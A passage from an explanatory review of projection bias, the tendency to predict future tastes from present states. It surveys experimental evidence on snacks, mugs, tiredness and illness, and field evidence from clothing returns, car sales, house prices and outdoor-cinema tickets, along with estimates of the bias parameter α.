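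Participants stated how many days they expected to go if they held a coupon that paid between $1 and $7 for each daily visit in a given week. They also chose between the coupon and various sums of money. Someone who values a $5-per-visit coupon at $10, for example, seems to expect about two visits. These choices give people a reason to answer truthfully, but their answers are not pure forecasts, because some people might value the coupon as a way of making themselves go.

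Acland and Levy reported that the treatment group made 0.188 more gym visits a week than the control group in the eight weeks after the payments ended. This roughly doubled average attendance, but the difference largely disappeared after the winter break. Before the paid month, both groups predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they actually made, and afterwards they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Acland and Levy attributed this to people underestimating their present bias.

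Acland and Levy's evidence for projection bias comes from how the forecasts changed. Both groups lowered their predictions over the month, but for weeks without a coupon, the treatment group lowered theirs by 0.421 visits a week less than the control group did. If participants in the treatment group had foreseen a new habit at the start, they should have revised their forecasts by as much as the control group. Acland and Levy infer that these participants noticed the habit only once they had it. For weeks with a coupon, however, the two groups made similar predictions both times.

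*Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* (März 2019) shows that Acland and Levy reported erroneous estimates, and that the correct ones don't confirm that a habit formed. Participants who predicted no lasting increase were therefore right. The experiment provides no good evidence that people fail to foresee their habits, but it doesn't refute projection bias either, since there was no change of taste to mispredict. The inflated forecasts are a separate finding, because the control group made them too.

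### Adapting to illness

The evidence on illness is more extensive. Sackett and Torrance asked people to rate life on long-term dialysis on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Non-patients rated it 0.39 on average, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a study of colostomies found a similar gap, with non-patients predicting 0.80 and patients reporting 0.92. In both cases, healthy people seem to underestimate how much patients get used to their condition.

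These studies compare different people, so the gap could partly reflect differences between those who fall ill and those who don't. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel avoided this problem by questioning the same people twice. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, both with a transplant and without one. Patients who got a transplant reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one, so both groups had overestimated the effect of their outcome.

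The main objection is that the groups may use the scale differently. A dialysis patient who rates her life at 0.8 may mean that it is good for someone on dialysis. Her actual experience could then be as bad as healthy people predict. Asking the same person twice doesn't solve this, because she may use the scale differently a year later. If patients became more generous in their ratings over time, the transplant recipients should have given higher ratings than they predicted, but they gave lower ones. However, recipients might compare themselves with healthy people while patients without a transplant compare themselves with the sick, which would produce errors in both directions.

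Several studies tested the objection. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson got non-patients to think more carefully about adaptation, and their predictions moved closer to patients' ratings. This suggests that forgetting about adaptation causes part of the gap, though it doesn't show how much. Cohn asked people to estimate how much of the time paraplegics and lottery winners were in a good, neutral or bad mood, rather than to rate their quality of life. People who knew a paraplegic or a lottery winner predicted much more adaptation between one month and one year after the event than people who didn't.

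Loewenstein and colleagues added newer evidence in 2003. When Baron and colleagues made the scales more precise, the gap between healthy people's predictions and patients' ratings widened, though it should have narrowed if vague wording had caused it. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tested whether healthy people underrate life with an illness because they think only about the illness. When the researchers encouraged healthy people to consider the rest of life as well, their predictions fell further below the patients' ratings.

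Choices between treatments don't depend on a rating scale. Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, and 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that a day of life becomes more valuable when death is near, and that healthy people don't fully foresee this. If so, healthy people who write instructions for their future care may refuse treatment they would later want, which is a medical form of underbuying. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and the question was purely hypothetical for the healthy group.

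These studies make it unlikely that differences in the use of the scale explain the whole gap, but they don't establish how much of it is projection bias. Even if projection bias explained the whole gap, the dialysis ratings wouldn't determine α. A prediction of 0.39 fits an α of 0.5 if dialysis would feel like 0.22 to someone who had not adapted at all, and an α of 1 if it would feel like 0.39. To estimate α, researchers would need to know how dialysis feels before any adaptation as well as after it.

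## What do experiments show about the size of the error?

To calculate α, a researcher needs to know what a person wants now, what she predicts she will want later, and what she actually wants later. These are easier to measure for hunger than for dialysis, because most office workers are full after lunch and hungry again by late afternoon.

### Snacks for the following week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They didn't say that it was an experiment. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something unhealthy (crisps, nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers bar). Half of them chose right after lunch and half late in the afternoon. Within each half, some would get the snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon,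 which made four groups of 50. These are the shares that chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Would be hungry when the snack came | Would be full when the snack came |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People choosing a snack to eat a week later allowed for how hungry they would be, since more of them chose an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon than for after lunch. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, although it had no bearing on how hungry they would be when they ate the snack.

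Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78% and the 26% as true preferences, because those two groups chose in the same state in which they would eat. On that assumption, hunger raises the share by 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have lowered their share by 52 points but lowered it by only 36. The 16-point shortfall implies an α of 16/52, or about 0.31. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry raised their share by 22 points too little, which implies an α of 22/52, or about 0.42.

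These figures are rough, because α applies to utilities and the table shows shares of people. Suppose hunger adds $1 to the value everyone places on a chocolate bar, compared with an apple. Out of 100 people, the 52 whose choice depends on hunger are those who prefer the apple by less than $1 when they are full. With an α of only 0.1, a hungry person choosing for a time when she will be full overvalues the bar by 10 cents. If 16 of the 52 prefer the apple by less than 10 cents, that small error is enough to produce the 42% in the table. If another 22 prefer it by more than 90 cents, the same α produces the 56%. With other distributions of tastes, any α above 0 and below 0.5 could fit both figures.

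The groups were also small, with 50 people in each, so chance alone could explain the 16-point shortfall. The four groups together provide stronger evidence. If hunger at the moment of choice had no effect, a difference as large as the one Read and van Leeuwen found would arise less than four times in 1,000.

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen brought the snacks and let everyone choose again. Most of the people who had chosen fruit now took an unhealthy snack, and almost nobody switched the other way. Projection bias can't explain this, because even in the group that was full on both days, 62% of those who had chosen fruit switched. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to present bias, because a chocolate bar gives its pleasure immediately and does its harm later.

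The size and even the direction of the error therefore depend on which choices it is measured against. Compared with what people took on the day, those who chose while hungry for a time when they would be full chose too few unhealthy snacks rather than too many, since 42% picked one in advance and about 80% took one when it was in front of them. The α of 0.31 makes sense only if the better measure of what people want is what they choose a week ahead, when they are as hungry or full as they will be on the day. The choices on the day are also an imperfect measure, because many people felt they ought to stick to their first choice until Read and van Leeuwen told them they needn't.

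### Mugs and doses

Prices avoid the problem with shares, because they measure how much each person values something. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, some participants received a coffee mug and others didn't. On average, the owners wanted $6.37 to sell their mugs, and the buyers would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39.

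Owning a mug therefore changed its value by $4.52. The owners' guess was $2.08 too high, which gives an α of about 0.46, and the buyers' guess was $1.98 too low, which gives about 0.44. But these guesses were about other people, so the participants could have misjudged either the effect of ownership on themselves or how much strangers resemble them.

Loewenstein and Adler showed participants a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and predict how much they would sell it for. When the same participants later received the mug, they wanted significantly more for it than they had predicted. Comparing people's predictions with their own later prices gives better evidence that they mispredict their tastes than comparing different people does, but the experiment covers only the change from not owning to owning.

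The heroin addicts were also predicting their own tastes when they valued an extra dose to be taken later. They valued it almost twice as much before that day's treatment as after it. The α this implies depends on the state they would be in when they took the dose.

If the patients would be craving the dose when they took it, those who chose before treatment valued it correctly and those who chose afterwards undervalued it by nearly half. An error that large requires an α of almost 0.5 if the dose is worth nothing to someone whose craving is satisfied, and a higher α if it is worth something. If the patients would instead take the dose when their craving was already satisfied, those who chose before treatment overvalued it, and α could be much smaller. For example, if the dose is worth ten times as much to a patient who is craving it, an α of 0.1 would make a patient who chose while craving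 value it at 1.9 times its true worth.

### Tiredness and impatience

*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) studies a state other than an appetite like hunger or craving. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates.

Participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. Augenblick and Rabin measure this present bias with β (beta), the weight that people give to later costs and benefits compared with immediate ones. They estimate β at 0.83. When participants predicted their own later choices, they gave little sign of knowing about their present bias.

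Participants also showed projection bias, choosing 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished some than when they hadn't yet started. Choosing less work for a later date is a mistake, because the tiredness will have worn off by then. Choosing to do less additional work on the same day is at least partly reasonable.

Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, shows how easily an observer could confuse the two biases. Let D′(e) be how unpleasant it is to go on working after e hours, which increases as a person gets tired. Someone who has worked for s hours so far predicts it to be

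D̃′(e | s) = (1 − α)D′(e) + αD′(s)

In his example, Anna, a student, has an exam the next day. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her, and after e hours the unpleasantness of another hour is e, so she should stop after three hours. But her α is 0.5. Before she starts, she isn't tired, so she expects studying to be only half as unpleasant as it will be and plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans to study for four in total, and after three she stops.

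Anna studies for the right amount of time, because at each moment she knows how tired she is. Her only mistake was in her plan. Suppose an observer knows that she planned six hours and did three, and assumes that she predicted her tiredness correctly. The observer could conclude that an hour of study is worth 6 to her, and that she gives this delayed benefit only half its proper weight when she has to do the work. This account, with a β of 0.5 and no projection bias, fits her behaviour just as well.

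The two accounts lead to opposite advice. A way to commit to six hours of study would help Anna if she is impatient, but if she has projection bias, it would make her study twice as long as she should.

Giving up can be misread in the same way. Kaufmann also considers tasks that bring no reward unless the person finishes them. Suppose a college application takes six hours and is worth 11 to a student with the same α and costs as Anna. The work will cost her 18 in total, so she shouldn't start, but when rested she expects it to cost only 9. After about 50 minutes, the remaining work seems to cost more than 11, and she quits. She may seem to lack self-control, but Kaufmann points out that she is better off than if she had committed herself to finishing.

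Researchers can separate present bias from projection bias by independently varying the date of the work and how tired the person is when she chooses. Present bias makes work today less attractive than work next week, however tired she is. Projection bias makes work next week less attractive to her when she has just finished a hard session than when she is about to start one. Augenblick and Rabin made both comparisons and found both effects.

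The α implied by their 4–12% depends on how tired participants were. With Anna's costs, being tired reduces the amount of work a person chooses for a later day by a fraction equal to α times D′(s), divided by the wage. If a participant was so tired that doing another task felt as bad as losing half its wage, a drop of 4–12% would imply an α between 0.08 and 0.24. If it felt only as bad as losing a quarter of the wage, α would be between 0.16 and 0.48.

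Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, tested how well people predict their willingness to work when tired. They paid online workers to count how often a symbol appeared in a grid, which took about 75 seconds per grid. After five grids, workers were willing to do an average of 10.6 more for each dollar. After 20 grids, a second group was willing to do only 6.8. A third group predicted after five grids how many they would be willing to do after 20, and overestimated by about 30%. That error of about two grids per dollar is roughly half the 3.8-grid difference between fresh and tired workers, so α would be about 0.5.

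This estimate could be too low. The fresh workers stated how many grids they would do for $2 and the tired ones how many they would do for $3, and people tend to do less per dollar as the job gets longer. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that if the burden of the work rises with the square of the number of grids, fresh workers would have done about 8.7 grids per dollar for $3. Tiredness would then account for a difference of only 1.9 grids per dollar, and an error of two would mean that workers expected tiredness to have almost no effect on them. The estimate could also be too high, because the workers had never done 20 grids before, and some of their error may have come from not knowing how tedious the task would get rather than from projection bias.

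Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also asked other participants, who did the same task, to predict the average answers of the fresh and the tired workers. Participants who were still fresh overestimated what tired workers would do by about 50%, compared with the 30% error workers made about themselves. If people are also worse at predicting others' tastes for mugs than their own, the figures of 0.46 and 0.44 exaggerate how badly people predict their own tastes.

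From this part of the experiment, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that people put a weight of 0.23 on their own current willingness to work when they predict other people's. This assumes that every grid is equally unpleasant. If the total unpleasantness instead rises with the square of the number of grids, the estimate is 0.41.

### Is the error the same in both directions?

The size of the error may depend on whether people are predicting a hot state from a cold one or the reverse, although the formula with a single α makes it equal in both directions. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people in a cold state may struggle to imagine an unusual hot one, such as intense curiosity, while people in a hot state may be too absorbed in it to think about the future at all. Many early experiments couldn't settle this because they tested only whether people in a cold state underestimated a hot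 one.

In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel (2014) asked people to bid on foods and varied their hunger both when they bid and when they would eat. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. According to *Our Estimates of Food Value Run “Hot” and “Cold”*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, people made these errors because they misjudged how tasty the food would be, and their beliefs about how healthy it was didn't seem to matter.

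Calculating α from the errors also requires knowing how much hunger raises the value of a snack. If hunger raises it by 50 cents, an error of 20 cents implies an α of 0.4, and if hunger raises it by $1, the same error implies 0.2. But the two directions give almost the same α as each other, however large the effect of hunger is.

The other experiments can be compared in the same way:

| What people predicted or chose | One direction | The other direction |
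|---|---|---|
| Bids for snacks | Hungry people bid 20¢ too much | Full people bid 19¢ too little |
| Shares choosing an unhealthy snack | Hungry people 16 points too high | Full people 22 points too low |
| Prices of mugs | Owners' guess $2.08 too high | Buyers' guess $1.98 too low |
| Grids that other people would do per dollar | Tired people's guess 2.2 too low | Fresh people's guess 3.4 too high |

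Read and van Leeuwen also concluded that the two errors were about equal, although they compared how far people adjusted (36 points for the hungry and 30 for the full) rather than how far they fell short. The choice of measure doesn't affect the test, because the adjustment and the shortfall add up to 52 points for each group. But the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed a true difference of 20 points between the two errors.

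The grids are the exception, and experience may explain why. The tired participants had recently been fresh, but the fresh ones had not yet been tired. Tired participants underestimated fresh ones by about 21%, and fresh participants overestimated tired ones by 50%. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that projection accounts for about 21 percentage points in both directions, and that not knowing the task accounts for the other 29 points of the fresh participants' error. That is plausible, but they reach this split by assuming that projection is equally strong in both directions, so the split is not evidence for that assumption.

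The evidence for equal errors is therefore good for hunger and mugs, but weaker for states people haven't yet experienced. It somewhat supports the idea that the coat buyer could average what she would pay on cold and mild days, since she has experienced many of both.

### Does experience cure it?

Unfamiliar states do produce large errors. Read and van Leeuwen mention a study in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. But inexperience is not the whole explanation, because people also make the error with hunger, which they know well. Read and van Leeuwen chose a situation as ordinary as a trip to the snack machine, and their participants still made the error.

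Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked one group of 223 participants, after five grids, when they were still fresh, to predict how much fresh workers would do. On average, they were right. After 20 grids they answered the same question again and lowered their predictions by about 19%, although they had learned nothing new about being fresh. They had also been told in advance that they would have to predict what both fresh and tired workers would do, so they had a reason to remember how being fresh felt.

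The change cost them money, because each prediction within five grids of the truth earned 50 cents and about 26% fewer predictions came that close. Their confidence did not increase with experience either. This is some of the best evidence for projection, because the same people made worse predictions after their own state changed, even though they knew more about the task.

Another group first predicted, while fresh, what tired workers would do. After completing 20 grids, they lowered their predictions by about 26%, which made them more accurate. This improvement may not reflect learning, because by then they were tired themselves. Someone who only projects her present state would also predict tired workers' choices better once she was tired.

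Financial incentives don't seem to remove the error. Participants in both the mug and grid experiments earned money for accurate predictions. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also cite a 2003 study by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, in which sellers in experimental markets still overestimated how much buyers would pay.

One reason experience may not help is that people misunderstand it. In a separate paper on what they call misattribution, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe a diner who has a surprisingly good meal at an unassuming restaurant. Part of his enjoyment comes from the surprise, but he credits all of it to the food and expects too much next time. Kaufmann describes a similar problem with states such as hunger. If a hungry person enjoys a mediocre sandwich and concludes that it was good, eating more sandwiches won't necessarily teach her how much her hunger contributed to her enjoyment.

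Direct feedback on predictions may work better than experience alone. Kaufmann cites an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which people predicted their own behaviour less overoptimistically after seeing how their earlier predictions turned out. But that experiment concerned present bias, and it might be easier for people to learn that they always do less than they plan than to learn that their errors change direction with their mood. A study registered as *Choice Misprediction* adapts Augenblick and Rabin's design to five sessions a few days apart, partly to test whether people's choices become more accurate.

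### Evidence against the pattern, and replications

People sometimes overestimate, rather than underestimate, how much their tastes will change. Read and van Leeuwen mention work by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how tired they would get of repeatedly eating a food or hearing a piece of music. In a study by Read and Loewenstein, people who chose snacks in advance picked more variety than they wanted when the time came, perhaps for the same reason.

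Projection bias predicts the opposite, that someone who likes a song now will overestimate how much she will like it later. The studies conflict with the view that nearly all mispredictions of taste fit a single pattern, but they don't undermine the results on hunger, where the state changes within hours whatever a person eats next week. People may have a theory about repetition, such as "I'll be sick of this by Friday", and apply it too strongly. If so, an α estimated from hunger would predict an error in the wrong direction.

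Researchers have also studied projection bias much less than present bias. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026) reviews research on errors in decisions about the future. Searches of two large databases between September 2023 and February 2024 found 18 empirical studies of projection bias that met the review's criteria, compared with 78 of present bias. The review included only peer-reviewed articles in English about decisions over time, so 18 is not the total number of studies on projection bias. The difference still suggests that researchers have had far fewer chances to check one another's results on projection bias.

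Fisher and Rangel confirmed the effect of hunger using bids instead of choices between snacks, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found the effect of tiredness using a different task from Augenblick and Rabin's. These experiments are not exact repetitions, so their agreement supports the existence of the bias more than any particular size. The evidence from the gym study is weaker, because März's correction removed the evidence that people had formed a new habit. The hunger and tiredness experiments don't have this problem, since both states clearly changed what people wanted.

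## Do real purchases show the error?

People who choose a snack or count symbols in a grid lose very little if they misjudge their later tastes. Someone buying a car or a house has much more reason to think ahead, and may take weeks to decide. Economists can't observe what these buyers predict about their own tastes, but they can find out what people bought on which day and what the weather was like.

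Researchers use these records to check whether the weather on the day of purchase affects demand for goods that people will use in all sorts of weather. They also check whether people are more likely to undo a purchase, for example by returning it, if they made it in extreme weather.

Suppose a mail-order firm sells the $110 coat to two kinds of customer. A hundred customers value it at about $200, so they order it in any weather and never return it. Another hundred are like the buyer in the earlier example, who values it at $120 on a cold day and $80 on a mild one. If they all open the catalogue on a mild day, the firm gets 100 orders and no returns. If they open it on a cold day, the firm gets 200 orders, and if half the parcels arrive on mild days, 50 coats come back. The cold weather doubles orders and raises the return rate from 0 to 25%. If everyone predicted their tastes correctly,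 the firm would get 100 orders and no returns in either case.

Real buyers can also have good reasons to respond to the weather. Someone renting a convertible for a weekend should consider the weather, because she will use the car only on those two days. Even someone who plans to keep a convertible for years has reason to buy it in spring rather than autumn, because she gets a full summer of use right away. The studies therefore concentrate on goods that last, and most of them compare the weather with what is normal for the time of year.

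### Winter clothes

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, applied the return test to about two million orders for cold-weather clothing. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, customers were 0.57 percentage points more likely to return the item, an increase of 3.95%. These figures imply about six more returns per 1,000 items, on top of the usual 144.

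The effect is small, but correct prediction can't easily explain its direction. Cold days tend to come together, so a customer who orders a coat on a cold day will probably also unpack it in cold weather. If she predicts her tastes correctly, cold weather on the day she orders should either have no effect on whether she keeps the coat or make her slightly more likely to keep it.

However, cold weather might attract a different kind of customer. People who stay indoors on a freezing day may browse a catalogue they would otherwise have ignored and order something they only half want. They would return more items than regular customers, even if they had correctly predicted how much they would like a warm coat. This would produce the same pattern of returns as projection bias, so the pattern alone can't rule it out.

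The small rise in returns also isn't a direct measure of α. Customers send clothes back for many reasons, such as a poor fit, and many who regret an order never get round to returning it. Conlin and colleagues therefore fitted a structural model, a set of equations for how a customer decides what to order and what to keep. The model assumes that she predicts her future tastes according to the formula with α, and the researchers looked for the value of α that made the model best match the records.

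As with the bids for snacks, estimating α also requires knowing how much the state really changes the value of the good. Suppose a customer would pay $40 more on a cold day than on a mild one for a coat that will be worn on 100 days. Then α is 0.4 if each day's wear is really worth $1 more in cold weather, but only 0.2 if it is worth $2 more.

Conlin and colleagues estimate α at about 0.5, close to the figures from the mug and grid experiments, even though their method is completely different. The agreement is encouraging, but all of these estimates could easily change under different assumptions.

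The test also can't show exactly what the customers got wrong. A person who orders a coat in a cold spell may correctly expect an ordinary winter but overestimate how much she will want the coat on milder days. Or she may know how much she will want it in any weather but expect an unusually cold winter. Either error would make her too ready to order the coat and more likely to return it.

### Convertibles and four-wheel drives

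Cars are a harder test for projection bias because the stakes are much higher. In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012) analyzed more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles between 2001 and 2008, from about 20% of new-car dealerships in the United States. They matched each sale to the weather in one of roughly 200 local areas. Their comparisons account for the time of year, so they measure the effect of a week being warmer, cloudier or snowier than usual for that place and season.

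| Type of vehicle | Weather | Usual share of sales | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 20°F warmer than normal | 2.6% | Up 0.22 points (8.5%) |
| Four-wheel drive | Snowstorm of about 10 inches | 33.5% | Up about 2 points (6%) over the next 2–3 weeks |
| Black | 20°F warmer than normal | 12.6% | Down 0.26 points (2.1%) |
| Black | Clear instead of overcast | 12.6% | Down 0.71 points (5.6%) |

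When Busse and colleagues published the car results in 2015, they reported that an extra 10°F raised convertibles' share of sales by 2.7%, about a third less per degree than in the 2012 version.

Even the smaller effect is hard to explain by the use a buyer gets from the car during the warm spell. If she keeps it for five years, one warm week is about 0.4% of that time. Unusually warm weeks also raised convertible sales in autumn, including in November, just before months when owners would mostly keep the roof up. Present bias makes buyers give more weight to the first few days, but Busse and colleagues argue that even very strong present bias can't easily explain effects of this size.

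Extra heat did not affect convertible sales when the daily high was already above about 80°F. This fits projection bias, because unusual warmth should matter only if it changes how much a person would enjoy driving with the roof down. A rise from 50°F to 70°F does that, but a rise from 85°F to 95°F may not.

Like the shares of people choosing a snack, these shares of sales don't determine α, because they also depend on how many buyers were almost indifferent between a convertible and another car.

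Busse and colleagues also tried the return test on cars by following individual vehicles through the records. Owners seemed more likely to trade in a car quickly if they had bought it on a day with abnormal weather.

The evidence from cars is weaker than the evidence from clothes. A customer can return a coat for a refund, but someone who trades in a nearly new car usually loses a lot of money, so many owners who regret the purchase will keep the car anyway. The records also cover only a fifth of dealerships, so if owners chose a dealer at random for the trade-in, the researchers would miss about four in five early trade-ins. And people trade in cars for many reasons other than regret, such as a new job or a new baby.

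### Swimming pools

A house lasts even longer than a car, and its buyer usually can't move in for weeks. Busse and colleagues used more than four million house sales to test whether a swimming pool adds more to the price in summer. They compared two sales of the same house, so permanent differences between houses with and without pools don't affect the result. They also allowed for seasonal changes in house prices generally. For example, if houses without pools sold for 3% more in summer than in winter, and houses with pools sold for 3.4% more, the effect of the pool would be 0.4 percentage points.

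They found an effect of that size. A house with a pool sold for about 0.4 percentage points more if the buyer signed the contract in summer rather than winter, or about $1,600 for an average one.

The delay between signing and moving in helps to rule out the possibility that buyers paid more for a pool because they could use it soon. Sales closed two months after the contract on average, so a buyer who wants to use the pool immediately should pay most for it in spring, expecting to move in by summer. But buyers valued pools very highly in August, when it was hot, even though they wouldn't move in until October or later. Present bias doesn't explain this either, since a pool gives no immediate pleasure to someone who hasn't moved in.

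Central air conditioning also added more to a house's price in summer, as projection bias predicts. But Busse and colleagues found no seasonal change in the value of a fireplace or a larger plot of land. Plot size is a weak test, because people may enjoy a garden in many kinds of weather. The fireplace result is harder to reconcile with projection bias, since one would expect people to want a fireplace most in winter. Fireplaces may add too little to a house's value for the effect to show up in prices.

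The pool effect is also surprisingly small. Suppose a pool gives its owner $20,000 of value over the time she has the house, all of it during the warm half of the year. The pool is worth twice its average daily value on a summer day and nothing on a winter day. If α were 0.5, she would value the pool at $30,000 in summer and $10,000 in winter. A seasonal difference of $1,600 would imply an α of only 0.04.

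House prices may understate the bias of individual buyers, though. Sellers and their agents look at what similar houses sold for in recent months, and a mortgage lender may refuse to finance an unusually high price. In places where people swim for most of the year, the value of a pool also varies less than in this example, so the same $1,600 would imply a larger α. But the result suggests that large errors about snacks and mugs needn't lead to equally large errors in market prices.

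### Were the buyers responding sensibly?

Weather could affect when people buy rather than what they buy. If someone buys a convertible on a warm Saturday that she had planned to buy the following week, she hasn't made a mistake. If all the extra Saturday sales were like hers, an equal drop in sales would follow.

Busse and colleagues tested whether the weather only changes when people buy. They estimated how the weather on one day affects sales on later days, then added up the effects. If only the timing changed, the total would be zero. The 2015 version accounted for the weather on each of the previous 60 days. They found that short-term shifts in timing could not explain the rise in convertible sales, or most of the rise in four-wheel-drive sales.

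Clothing sales show a similar lack of offsetting losses. Roth Tran (2022) studied daily sales at the stores of a national clothing and sporting-goods brand, and found lasting weather effects even after allowing for customers who went to a different kind of store, bought from the brand's website or came back another day. This makes it less likely that weather effects in general are only changes in when people buy. It doesn't show that the customers made mistakes, though, because someone who would have bought a jacket on impulse may have stayed at home in the rain and never missed it.

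Roth Tran also found that sales responded less to rain, snow and cold in places with more experience of them. People there may have learned not to let one snowy day influence what they buy, or they may already own snow boots. More experience of extreme heat didn't weaken the response to it.

Good weather may also help people learn about the car. A convertible is easier to try out on a warm day, and the test drive may correctly convince a customer that she would enjoy owning one. Busse and colleagues point out that clouds don't prevent a test drive with the roof down, yet cloud cover had a large effect on convertible sales. People who had owned a convertible before also responded to the weather, although they had much less to learn about what driving one is like.

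The evidence from previous owners is the more convincing of the two. Someone who has never owned a convertible could learn from a drive in sunshine how pleasant the car is at its best, which a drive under clouds would not teach them. Someone who has owned one through several summers and winters should already know this.

The rise in four-wheel-drive sales after a snowstorm is harder to interpret than the rise in convertible sales on a warm day, because buyers may learn more from snow than from sunshine. A driver whose car gets stuck on a hill, for example, learns something useful about whether she needs four-wheel drive. A storm may also damage cars that people then have to replace.

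Cheerfulness alone wouldn't explain why people choose more convertibles and fewer black cars in warm, sunny weather, and more four-wheel drives after snow. If sunshine cheers people up, they may spend more freely, but that would lead them to buy more cars of every kind. A more specific effect of mood, such as a preference for brighter colours on brighter days, could still contribute to the result for black cars.

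### Tickets for an outdoor cinema

An outdoor cinema in Munich provides an unusually clean test because each ticket is valid for only one evening. Buchheim and Kolaska (2016), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, analyzed its online ticket orders from 2004 to 2011. Tickets cost €5.70. The cinema showed the film even if it rained and gave no refunds, and its website warned customers about this before they paid.

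The weather on the day of the order shouldn't matter to someone buying a ticket for next week. In Munich it is also almost useless as a forecast, because summer weather there changes quickly. Buchheim and Kolaska found that sunshine on one day barely helped predict sunshine the next evening, and didn't help at all for later evenings.

Customers nevertheless ordered 40–50% more advance tickets on a completely sunny day than on a completely cloudy one. The effect was about as large for tickets bought three or four weeks ahead as for those bought a few days ahead. With the day's average weather held constant, orders were also 16–20% higher in a sunny hour than in a cloudy one, although the result for mornings alone was not statistically significant.

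Customers did pay some attention to the weather expected during the film. They ordered more tickets one and two days ahead when the evening of the film turned out to be sunny, presumably because they had seen the forecast. For tickets bought two days ahead, sunshine on the evening of the film had about the same effect as sunshine on the day of the order. For tickets bought three days ahead, sunshine on the evening of the film had almost no effect, but sunshine on the day of the order still had an effect.

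Buchheim and Kolaska think it unlikely that customers buy early in good weather because they fear the film will sell out. The cinema had 1,300 seats, and an hour of sunshine four days before a film gives customers little reason to expect a full house. They also found no sign that sunny days merely brought forward orders that customers would otherwise have placed within the next few days.

Experience didn't seem to reduce the error. About half the orders came from people who had bought tickets online more than once, and these customers responded to the weather at least as strongly as the average customer. So did customers who had previously sat through a film in the rain. This agrees with the hunger experiments, in which people made errors about a state they knew well.

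The cinema gave no refunds, so Buchheim and Kolaska looked at unused tickets instead of returns. Between 2009 and 2011, customers used 88% of the 4,102 online orders and let the rest expire. They were more likely to let a ticket expire if they had bought it in fine weather, which suggests that the weather had led some of them to buy tickets they didn't want enough to use.

The cinema result is larger than the results for cars or returned clothes, but this doesn't mean α is larger. A ticket costs less than a meal out, so a customer has little reason to think carefully, and a small change in her prediction may make her buy. She is also predicting her tastes for only one evening, rather than for 100 days of wear.

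### Projection bias or salience?

The cinema's customers may have predicted their tastes correctly but been swayed by salience, which means giving extra weight to a feature because it stands out at the moment of choice. On a warm day, a convertible's folding roof stands out more than its small boot, so a buyer may pay too much for the roof even if she correctly predicts how often she will enjoy it.

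Salience can produce the same purchases as projection bias. Suppose the coat's $100 lifetime value comes entirely from its warmth. If a cold day makes the buyer give warmth 20% too much weight and a mild day makes her give it 20% too little, she will pay $120 on a cold day and $80 on a mild one. Projection bias with α at 0.4 gives the same prices. She will also regret the purchase in the same circumstances, because warmth no longer stands out on a mild day, so the return test can't separate the two explanations either.

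Projection bias and salience differ in what the buyer believes. The coat is worth $1.50 to her on a cold day and $0.50 on a mild one. If asked on a cold day how much she would value wearing it on a mild day, a buyer with projection bias would answer $0.90. A buyer affected only by salience would correctly answer $0.50 and still pay too much for the coat. But purchase records don't contain such answers.

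Buchheim and Kolaska tested indirectly for salience. Suppose a sunny day makes customers focus on the weather when they consider an outdoor film. Sunshine should then make them more eager to buy a ticket if the forecast for the evening of the film is good, but not if it is bad, because thinking about the rain makes the film less attractive. But sunshine mostly raised orders whatever the forecast.

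Projection bias can explain this, because the formula adds the effects of today's weather and the forecast separately. Sunshine today therefore raises a customer's valuation by the same amount whether the forecast is good or bad. Orders probably won't rise by the same amount in both cases, though, because the increase also depends on how many people were already close to buying.

Buchheim and Kolaska conclude that two other explanations fit their findings equally well. People may expect today's sunshine to continue, even though it doesn't predict later weather in Munich. Or the sunshine may remind them that the outdoor cinema exists. A reminder needn't involve a mistake, since a person may buy a ticket she would have wanted anyway if she had thought of it. Records of how many people visited the ticket website without buying would help test this second explanation. If sunshine only reminded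 people, it should bring more visitors to the website without making each visitor more likely to buy.

Extrapolation is a less likely explanation for car purchases. Nearly everyone who buys a convertible in a warm November knows that winter is coming. Busse and colleagues cite a study by Krueger and Clement in which Brown University students estimated local temperatures throughout the year reasonably well. They also note that people can find information about the weather much more easily than about their own future enjoyment. But some psychological experiments suggest that being hot or cold makes hot or cold weather seem more likely, and Busse and colleagues don't try to separate the two errors.

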